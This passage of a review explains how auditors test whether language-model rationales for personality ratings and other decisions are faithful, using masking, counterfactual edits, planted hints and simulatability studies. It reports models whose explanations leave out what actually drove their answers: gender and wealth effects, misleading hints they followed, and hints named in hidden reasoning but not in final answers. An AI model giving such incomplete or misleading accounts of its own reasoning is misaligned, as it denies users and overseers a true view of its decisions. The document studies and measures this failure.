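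PsyTEx removed passages that the model had tagged as relevant, whereas LEX-EC keeps only kinds of words chosen in advance. The nurse's first sentence would become "I have been a _ on a _ for _" if none of the missing words is on the lists of emotional vocabulary.

Harbison and Goel had LLMs label the original and the masked texts "high" or "low" on each trait. They used three kinds of text:

- all 2,468 essays in the Essays collection, with an average of 672 words
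- the 226 student introductions, with an average of 89 words
- single Facebook statuses by 164 users, with an average of 17 words, chosen so that about half the users were "high" on each trait

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic labelled the student posts, the statuses and a sample of 226 essays. Only GPT-5.4-mini labelled the full set of essays. Harbison and Goel chose one model and prompt to highlight for each kind of text. The table shows the correlation between that model's labels and the questionnaire labels, before and after masking.

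| Trait | Essays (GPT-5.4-mini) | Student posts (GPT-4o-mini) | Facebook statuses (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.168 → 0.158 | −0.045 → −0.035 | −0.020 → 0.066 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.220 → 0.121 | −0.026 → −0.111 | 0.163 → 0.088 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 → 0.147 | 0.226 → 0.062 | 0.064 → 0.028 |
| Agreeableness | 0.151 → 0.150 | −0.036 → 0.045 | −0.016 → −0.027 |
| Neuroticism | 0.115 → 0.083 | 0.024 → 0.078 | 0.184 → −0.058 |

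On the essays, masking reduced the correlation for conscientiousness by almost half and left those for agreeableness and openness nearly unchanged. With 2,468 essays, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the drop for conscientiousness is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4-mini's instructions were to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns, but its labels for conscientiousness depended heavily on the content words. The instruction to judge by "word choice" does allow some use of them.

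All five correlations on the essays were statistically significant before and after masking, but they were weak. Harbison and Goel also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, given how often each label occurs. It was 0.220 for conscientiousness before masking and only 0.044 for neuroticism. They conclude that a detectable association doesn't make the labels reliable for individuals.

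In the student posts, extraversion was the only trait with a fairly consistent signal. Across five models and two prompts, the signal was significant in seven of ten cases before masking and in two afterwards. Students had been asked to mention their hobbies for the class, so many posts directly described their social lives, and masking removed these descriptions. The other traits were harder to test because the labels were uneven, with 90 per cent of the students labelled "high" on openness.

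The Facebook statuses contained very little usable evidence. Only four of 50 correlations were significant before masking, and chance would produce two or three at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Harbison and Goel repeated the masking with two GPT-4o prompts, and none of the correlations remained significant. The masked statuses had about ten words left on average, only two of them from the emotional and cognitive lists.

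The drop for conscientiousness does not prove that there is a shortcut, because masking would remove "check" and "lists" from the nurse's text along with "nurse" and "ward", and the first two are proper evidence of the trait. An auditor could separate the two kinds of evidence by masking only occupations or only descriptions of behaviour. A stable correlation does not prove that a shortcut is absent either, because the use of function words and emotional words can also vary with gender or age.

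Like PsyTEx, LEX-EC compares the model's labels with the questionnaire labels rather than with the model's own earlier labels, so many agreeableness labels could have changed even though the result stayed at 0.15. LEX-EC also lacks a random control, as PsyTEx does, so part of each drop may occur because the texts look strange.

### Asking for a different kind of reason

Harbison and Goel also examined whether a prompt can change the reasons a model gives. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 226 student posts and justified each label, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that asked it to judge by language alone. One annotator sorted the justifications for extraversion into linguistic reasons, topical or demographic reasons, and combinations of the two.

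The share of purely linguistic justifications rose from 50.0 per cent with the basic prompt to 67.7 per cent with the linguistic prompt. Even with the linguistic prompt, 31.9 per cent still relied at least partly on topics or demographics. The type of reason hardly distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Based on Harbison and Goel's counts, labels with linguistic reasons were right 60 per cent of the time under the basic prompt, compared with 59 per cent for labels with topical or mixed reasons. Under the linguistic prompt, the rates were 57 and 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few posts. Under the basic prompt, references to sport and fitness appeared 14 times each with correct and incorrect "high" labels.

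The masking results suggest that the linguistic reasons were also incomplete. With the same model, posts and linguistic prompt, masking the content lowered the correlation for extraversion from 0.226 to 0.062. Most of the usable signal was therefore in the content, although two-thirds of the justifications cited language. A developer who asked for linguistic reasons would get rationales that appear to rely less on hobbies and jobs, but the labels might still rely on them just as much.

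This part of the evidence is limited to one trait and one small model from 2024. There was no second annotator, so the reliability of the categories was not measured. The categories can also be hard to apply. For example, one justification said that the text lacked "social or outgoing language" and focused on academic interests. The annotator classed it as linguistic, but it could just as well count as topical.

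### Walk the Talk: comparing effects with mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method that measures omissions and false citations together. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but none mentioned gender.

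The method has four steps:

1. A second LLM lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and suggests other values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest kept.
3. The model under test answers the original and the rewritten questions many times, with explanations. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each.
4. The auditor calculates how much each concept changed the answers and how often the explanations gave it as a reason.

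For a question x and a concept C, the causal effect is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x)),

where c′ stands for each alternative value and P(Y | …) for the probabilities of the possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)), is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations that present C as a reason, averaged over the original and rewritten questions. The faithfulness of the explanations for x is then the correlation between the two across all the concepts:

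F(x) = correlation(CE, EE).

A score near 1 means that the explanations usually mention the concepts that matter and omit those that don't.

Suppose the auditor in the original example has the system write 50 rationales for the nurse's text. For simplicity, the table uses one changed version of the text per concept and counts mentions only in the rationales for the original text. One version changes the job to bartender, and each of the others deletes the passage about its concept.

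| Concept | Probability after the change | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.55 | 0.193 | 0.00 |
| Drug chart | 0.74 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Lists | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| Forgotten birthday | 0.86 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Garden | 0.81 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The correlation is about −0.4 because the rationales never mention the job, which has by far the largest effect of the five concepts. If every rationale also mentioned the job, the correlation would rise to about 0.5. But if the auditor had never thought of the job and had tested only the other four concepts, the same rationales would have scored about 0.7. A good score can therefore be misleading if the list of tested concepts leaves out an important influence.

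The score also doesn't show whether an influence raised or lowered the probability. The divergence is never negative, so the lists, which raised the probability, and the birthday, which lowered it, have almost the same value in the table. To check direction, an auditor has to look at the probabilities.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. Because a question contains only a few concepts, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent credible intervals.

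| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The individual omissions are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which man was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements, although the actions were just as ambiguous. Wealth had the largest effect in the question (0.64), but no explanation mentioned it.

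Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judgements when a question mentions social identity. Many people would approve of that caution, but the explanation still left it out. Across the social questions, they found this pattern more often in GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out an actual bias. GPT-3.5's omissions may therefore be more harmful, despite its higher score.

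Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a medical question about a collapsed cheerleader depended most on her mental state on arrival, which its explanations never mentioned. The explanations nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect on the answers.

The method works best when the auditor can change one concept without changing another, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Concepts in personality texts are often correlated, as the nurse's job and drug chart are. The list of concepts also comes from what the text describes, so it may not include the text's length or style.

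### Letting a program propose the candidates

An LLM can also suggest influences by reading a sample of the texts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a program groups the inputs by similarity and prompts an LLM with 30 of them to list what might affect the decision. Another LLM call creates two versions of each input, one with more of the proposed feature and one with less. The program then counts the pairs in which the decision changes. If the feature has no influence, about as many decisions should change in each direction.

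The program reports a feature if the imbalance is statistically significant and the feature appears as a reason in the model's explanations for no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. It uses a stricter significance threshold when it tests more features, because some features in a long list will appear significant by chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women by 3 to 5 percentage points without giving gender as a reason. A formal tone raised loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two versions of Gemma 3. Someone auditing only for demographic bias would probably not have tested formality, which could easily affect conscientiousness ratings too.

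To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to secretly favour or disfavour certain features. The program found 34 of the 40 planted biases. But it can find only what the LLM proposes. Also, every applicant in the hiring task was applying for a software engineering job, so Arcuschin and colleagues note that they did not test for occupational stereotypes. An auditor of a personality classifier should add the shortcuts in the first table to the program's list.

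### Whether occupation is legitimate evidence

A developer might defend the classifier by arguing that the nurse's job is real evidence of conscientiousness. Nursing requires care, careless people may avoid it or leave, and her eleven years on a surgical ward are a record of behaviour. A stranger who knew only her job might reasonably guess that she was more conscientious than average.

A developer could check whether this justifies the size of the effect by comparing questionnaire scores from people in both jobs. A probability of 0.82 corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 0.55 to odds of 1.2 to 1, so changing the job divided the odds by about 3.7. If the rest of the text is equally informative for both jobs, a change of that size is correct only if the odds of being "high" are 3.7 times as great for nurses as for bartenders. For example, if 60 per cent of nurses score high, about 29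 per cent of bartenders would have to. A smaller difference between the jobs would mean that the classifier exaggerates a real pattern, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did with gender and agreeableness.

Even an accurate group average can be the wrong evidence for judging an individual. If nurses are more careful than bartenders on average, using occupation raises the prediction equally for careless and careful nurses, and lowers it for a bartender who checks the till twice. Occupation is also no help when everyone being compared has the same job, such as when a hospital wants to know which nurses applying for a position are more careful. A researcher estimating average traits in a large population might still reasonably use it. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise leave it to the user to decide whether an unstated influence is a legitimate criterion.

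The user can make that decision only if the explanation discloses the influence. Faithfulness concerns what drove the output, so leaving out the largest influence is a fault whether or not that influence was proper. A faithful rationale for the 0.82 would give the writer's work as a nurse as the main reason for the high rating, and the double check and the lists as minor reasons. The hospital could then discount the rating, and a bartender with a low rating would know what to dispute.

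## Testing rationales written by language models

An LLM can both rate the nurse's text and write the rationale. It produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and everything already in the conversation can affect the next word. A rationale could therefore have influenced the score of 0.82 only if the model wrote it before the score.

| Source of the rationale | Could it have influenced the answer? | Why it might still be accurate |
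|---|---|---|
| The same model, before the answer | Yes | The answer may follow from it |
| The same model, after the answer | No | The same network processes the same text again and may pick out what mattered |
| A second model | Only if the first model received it before answering | The two models may rate texts in similar ways |

A rationale written before the rating can influence it without determining it, because the nurse's text is still in the prompt and can also affect the rating. A rationale written after the rating is a reconstruction, although it may be a good one, and asking for one in the initial prompt can still change the rating. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing ratings with and without the request. Harbison and Goel's prompts allow this comparison because they always required a label but only sometimes a justification.

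A model may not have written its output in the order shown on the screen. Reasoning models are LLMs that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their users often see only the answer and a short explanation, which the model may have written after reaching the rating in its hidden reasoning.

### PADO and ExPAM

In *PADO* (Yeo, Noh and colleagues, 2025), one LLM plays two "reasoners" and a "judge". Prompts give one reasoner a personality high on the trait and the other a personality low on it. Each reasoner explains what the emotional, cognitive and social content of a text reveals about the writer. The judge then receives the text, along with both explanations in random order, compares the explanations, and answers "high" or "low". The explanations come before the answer, so they can influence it. But the judge also has the text, as GPT-3.5 does in PsyCoT, and could decide from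 that alone.

One essay describes guilt about late-night eating. The "high" reasoner cited the guilt as a sign of self-awareness and conscientiousness, while the "low" reasoner cited it as a sign of poor self-control. The judge answered "high", which matched the writer's questionnaire. Because both reasoners used the same passage, citing it can't explain why the judge chose one answer over the other. An auditor could test whether the explanations affected the judge's answer by replacing one with an explanation of someone else's essay and running the judge again.

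Yeo and colleagues had five master's students and three doctoral students rate 15 examples of explanations for fluency, informativeness, relevance, specificity and coherence. The complete version of PADO scored highest overall, and its lead in specificity was statistically significant. These ratings don't test whether the explanations reflect what influenced the judge. PADO also raised GPT-4o's average F1 on Essays from 0.53 to 0.66, but if F1 refers to the "high" label, answering "high" every time would score about as well.

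*New Explainable LLM-Based Personality Assessment Method* (Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory, 2026) describes ExPAM, a system that combines a neural network's features with counts of words from a psychological dictionary. It puts the resulting patterns into a prompt, so the LLM has more than the text to use when it refines the trait scores and writes an explanation. On PANDORA, the scores had an average correlation of 0.240 with the users' own scores.

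Adding the patterns to the prompt improved a stricter measure of agreement by 15.8 per cent on PANDORA, so the patterns probably affect the scores. This doesn't show that a given explanation names the patterns that affected a given score. The laboratory describes an analysis of which language patterns go with which traits, and the abstract of an earlier submission, *ExPAM*, calls this analysis "qualitative". A direct test would be to delete the pattern cited in an explanation from the prompt and check whether the score changes.

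### Editing the reasoning

When the model writes its reasoning first, an auditor can change the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and check whether the rating follows. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses a sum to illustrate inserting mistakes. If "2 + 3 = 5" becomes "2 + 3 = 6", a model that relies on its written steps should carry the error into its answer. Whether models did so varied with the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues also caution that a model may treat the false sum as a typo, which is a weakness of the method.

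The same problem arises if the auditor changes the nurse's reasoning to say that she never checks the drug chart, because her text still contradicts it. A better replacement fits the text but stresses different parts of it. Suppose the model's original reasoning is that the writer's habits of double-checking things and keeping lists outweigh one forgotten birthday. The auditor replaces it with reasoning that forgetting family occasions and liking to do nothing outweigh a few careful habits. If the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.61, the reasoning influenced the rating, but if it only falls to 0.81, the reasoning had little effect.

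Cutting the reasoning short tests how much of it was necessary. If the model already returns 0.82 when the auditor makes it answer after three words of reasoning, the remaining words didn't change the rating. This may be common for personality ratings, which need no long calculation. It will become more common if newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

An answer can follow the reasoning closely even when the reasoning omits the main influence on the answer. Suppose the replacement reasoning above is what the model itself wrote about the bartender who checks the till twice. Neither piece of reasoning mentions a job, so each can be paired with either text, and the auditor can test all four combinations of text and reasoning.

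| | Reasoning written for the nurse | Reasoning written for the bartender |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's text | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Bartender's text | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Swapping only the reasoning lowers the nurse's probability by 0.21, while swapping only the text lowers it by 0.05, so the rating depends mostly on the reasoning. But the reasoning depends on the writer's job, which affects whether the model stresses her careful habits or her lapses. An auditor who tested only the link from reasoning to rating would approve a rationale that leaves out her job.

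None of this works for a rationale that the model wrote after the answer, because changing it can't affect a rating that already exists.

### Planting a cue

In another kind of test, the auditor adds a cue that should be irrelevant, finds the cases in which it changed the answer, and counts how often the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). When the right answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A, models often chose A for a new question and gave some other reason. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites these results as a sign that the reasons models write for their answers are often false.

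Reasoning models have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent of the time for DeepSeek R1.

Later work compared the reasoning with the answer shown to the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8 per cent of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer text mentioned the hint. Someone who saw only the answer text would have missed more than half of the cases.

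How often a model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer depended on the model and on the hint. Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7 per cent of its cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 19.6 per cent. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an even sharper contrast for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. That figure is approximate because it comes from a keyword search. An auditor who can obtain the reasoning should therefore read it as well as the rationale, even though the reasoning may also be incomplete.

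For a personality classifier, the cue could be a line above the text saying that an earlier reviewer rated the writer "low". Suppose the auditor adds it to 200 texts that the model had rated "high", and 60 ratings change to "low". Running the original prompt a second time changes ten ratings, so the cue probably accounts for about 50 of the 60. Only 12 of the 60 new rationales mention the earlier reviewer. Even if all 12 explain ratings that the cue changed, the rationales for the other 38 of those 50 ratings, or 76 per cent, leave it out.

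*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. The paper fairly objects to treating every omission as proof that the rest of the reasoning is false, but omitting a hint that affected the answer still misleads a reader who takes the rationale to be complete.

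The test also works only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues observe in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that the strongest models increasingly resist such cues, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Young's 10,506 cases show that many models in use in 2026 still followed such cues.

Most importantly for an audit, a model that mentions an earlier reviewer may still leave out the nurse's job, because the planted cue only tests whether the model discloses one artificial influence. To test the influence of occupation, the auditor has to vary occupation, as in the counterfactual tests of *Walk the Talk?*.

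### Asking for the smallest edit that would change the answer

Some self-explanations make a prediction that an auditor can test. Madsen and colleagues asked a model to edit a text as little as possible so that the model's own answer would change, then gave the edited text back to the same model in a new session. In the old session, the model might have given the opposite answer merely because it had been asked for an edit that would produce one. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a software position, changed the degree to computer science when asked for an edit, and accepted the edited application in a new session.

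They also asked for lists of the words that mattered and for versions of the text with those words blacked out. Without those words, the model should no longer be able to answer, so the prompt allowed "unknown". Results differed by task and type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits were reliable only for film reviews, while lists of important words were reliable for two other tasks but not for film reviews. Testing one kind of explanation on one task therefore can't replace testing the system in use.

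The wording of the request had little effect, including whether the prompts asked what "you" or "a human" would answer. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a model may not need knowledge of itself to produce a working edit. If it imitates human judgement well in both the rating and the edit, the two will agree. Anyone could get the nurse a low rating by rewriting the text so that she loses the drug chart, ignores the lists and misses her shifts. If the model proposes this edit and the rating drops, that is weak evidence that it can identify what mattered in the original text.

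Small edits are more informative, but models are worse at making them. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that when models could make edits of any size, they usually succeeded in changing their answer, but made far larger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they typically made one too small to change the answer.

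Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and natural language inference. For the simplest prompt, the table shows how often the edit changed the model's answer.

| Model | Film reviews (%) | Inference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4 | 87.2 |
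| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Each doubling in size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Both tasks had two possible answers, so a classifier that answered at random would appear to succeed half the time. Kalyvas and colleagues removed most randomness by always taking the model's most probable words. An auditor whose classifier gives unstable ratings should also request edits of similar size meant to leave the answer unchanged, and compare how often the answer changes under each kind of edit.

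In another condition, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. Its edits overlapped more with passages that people had marked as evidence, but they didn't reliably change the answer more often. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits inside marked passages rose from 42.5 to 60.2 per cent, while the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 92.0 to 82.4 per cent. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations more human-looking but less faithful, though their full results are more mixed. Compared with the simplest prompt, edits changed the answer more often in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and less often in nine, including all six for the three largest Qwen models. The evidence against the prompt is stronger when it is compared with a third condition, which kept the original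 rating in the conversation and changed the answer most often in 12 of the 20 combinations.

Suppose the LLM rating the nurse proposes changing "I check the drug chart twice" to "I forget to check the drug chart", and predicts that this would make her rating "low". In a new session, the probability for the edited text is 0.71. The edit lowered the probability, but not enough to make the rating "low", so the prediction was wrong. Changing her job to bartender lowered the probability to 0.55 without making her any less careful, so the model also failed to identify a part of the text that affected its rating more.

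### Using explanations to predict other answers

A self-explanation can be useful even if it leaves something out. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues measured it for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A model answered a yes-or-no question about a person or situation and explained its answer.
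2. The researchers chose a similar case from the same data. For most questions, it differed in no more than two features, such as age and education.
3. Five other LLMs, the predictors, tried to guess the model's answer to the similar case. They always received the original case and answer, and guessed once with the explanation and once without it.
4. The researchers compared the guesses with the model's actual answer.

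The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven data sets. Six contained records, such as those of patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave a company. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The records were real or realistic combinations of features, whereas changing one concept at a time can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, changing only an employee's position to "executive" can produce an executive with an entry-level salary.

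Let A be the share of right guesses. The simulatability gain is A with the explanation minus A without it. Because a high starting point leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also define a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

The normalized gain is the net share of the original errors that the explanation removes. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations misled the predictors. If someone guesses 70 of 100 ratings correctly without the nurse's rationale and 79 with it, the gain is 9 percentage points and the normalized gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent.

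All 18 models' explanations helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

| Model explaining its answers | Right guesses without explanation (%) | Right guesses with it (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
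| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave the most helpful explanations, even though it was right only 52.6 per cent of the time on average in the six data sets with known answers. A model can therefore explain poor predictions comparatively well. Similarly, answers that models gave with high confidence were no more accurate than the others, but the explanations for them helped the predictors more.

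The short explanations for users also helped more than the models' full reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this only with the Qwen models, whose reasoning was more than five times as long as the explanations. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part.

With explanations, the three weaker predictors improved by about 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about five. Without an explanation, all five predicted too often that the answer would change, and the explanations corrected much of this bias. Someone who already has a good sense of how the nurse's classifier behaves would probably learn less from its rationales than the headline figures suggest.

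### How much is self-knowledge?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent.

They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The difference is consistent and also appears in the Gemma models, which write no hidden reasoning they could consult. But it is small, since explanations by outside models provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore available to a model that knew only the question and the answer.

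In some cases, it mattered a great deal which model wrote the explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay and junior position given her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2's prediction changed and Sonnet's didn't. All five predictors guessed each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

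### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, all five predictors guessed wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so the explanation didn't necessarily cause the mistake.

In one example, based on 1994 census data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict whether a woman earned more than $50,000 a year. She was white, had never married, and worked full-time as a manager at a private company. Sonnet answered yes and called her occupation the dominant factor. It also discussed her working hours, age, education and the gap between men's and women's pay, but not her race or marital status. The researchers then described a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. The predictors expected another yes because the occupation hadn't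 changed, but Sonnet answered no.

The explanation left out whatever changed the answer. Since race and marital status changed together, the example can't show whether one of them mattered or only the combination did. Each question was also answered only once, so the difference could have been due to chance. An auditor would vary the two features separately and repeat each question many times.

In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so hidden bias was not the usual pattern. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task. For the nurse's classifier, this would mean that testing whether her careful habits affected the prediction as the explanation claims is as important as testing whether her job, which the explanation omits,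 affected it.

The averages also hide large differences between topics. The normalized gain was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations were worse than no explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men and explained that swerving would be an active intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

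A further test used short written questions about social stereotypes, which an LLM altered. These questions are closer to personality texts than patient records are, because they describe people's behaviour in words. The normalized gain was 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for both in the main experiment. It would be unwise to expect a gain of about 35 per cent on personality ratings without testing it.

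To run such a test, the auditor gives predictors the nurse's text, its rating of 0.82 and an altered text, and asks whether the new probability will stay above 0.70. If the altered text makes the nurse a bartender who still double-checks and makes lists, predictors who have read the rationale about those habits will probably say yes. The classifier returns 0.55, so the rationale misled them. Over a few hundred pairs, the normalized gain shows whether such failures are typical. The pairs should include changes in occupation, gender and style, because a rationale can help people predict the effect of every change in behaviour and still be useless for the influences it omits.

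### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for LLMs' explanations of their own answers. Their argument starts from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An LLM can give different answers and explanations when someone runs the same prompt twice, so a single run proves little.
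- A model reasons in the same way about similar inputs. Removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. An LLM may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or it may react to the strangeness of an altered text.

The first two points are good reasons to measure the noise floor by repeating each question, as Matton and colleagues did. Mayne and colleagues repeated their questions for two models and calculated the highest normalized gain possible given the models' inconsistency. This maximum was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. They also tried three versions of the prompt with Qwen3-32B, and the normalized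 gain stayed between 26.3 and 29.9 per cent.

The third point is more serious for personality texts. Mayne and colleagues could look up similar records, but nobody has a collection of texts by nurses and bartenders that differ in only two respects, so an auditor has to write or generate the altered texts. The classifier may then respond to accidental features of the new wording. Using several rewrites and a random control reduces this risk but does not remove it.

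The test is useful even when a model ignores the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of an LLM that still detects a sentiment after someone has removed all the words that express it. They acknowledge that this is evidence against an explanation that cited those words. If the nurse's rating stays at 0.82 without the drug chart and the lists, the auditor has learned that the rationale is wrong about their combined influence, whatever produced the rating.

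Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, because, they argue, an LLM has no access to the process that produced its answer. This seems too strong, since models' own explanations have a small advantage over those of outsiders. But because the advantage is small, little of an explanation's value may come from such access. They set simulatability aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it is rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility, so their argument doesn't address the kind of test in which self-explanations have done best.

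They propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They don't offer this as a substitute for faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". In high-stakes uses, they would have an LLM present arguments to a person, who would weigh them and make the decision. A hospital could use the rationale about the nurse as a list of passages to read and discuss with her. The drug chart and the lists are in her text whether or not they influenced the model. The 0.82 would need a separate justification unless tests showed that the passages explain it.

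## Combining the tests into a verdict

The tests on the nurse's text suggest that her job mattered more to the 0.82 than her double check did. Other people's texts may give different results, so her case alone can't show how often the system's rationales leave out a main reason.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Only prediction noise matters for a claim about the nurse alone, and averaging fifty runs of her text would reduce it. A claim about the system also involves data noise, which only a larger sample of texts can reduce.

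### Measuring the noise floor

The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to run every text twice without editing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale. It cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the models disagreed with their own earlier answers in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that a model's own results can vary by more than the reported gap between two models.

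Reruns don't measure sensitivity to wording. Any edit that changes a person's job or gender also changes some words, and the model may react to those words for reasons unrelated to the job or gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent, a difference of about seven questions. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9 per cent would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

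Yang and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions. Only five of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, and about six would do so by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The method can still detect real bias, as it found a clear effect of gender when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

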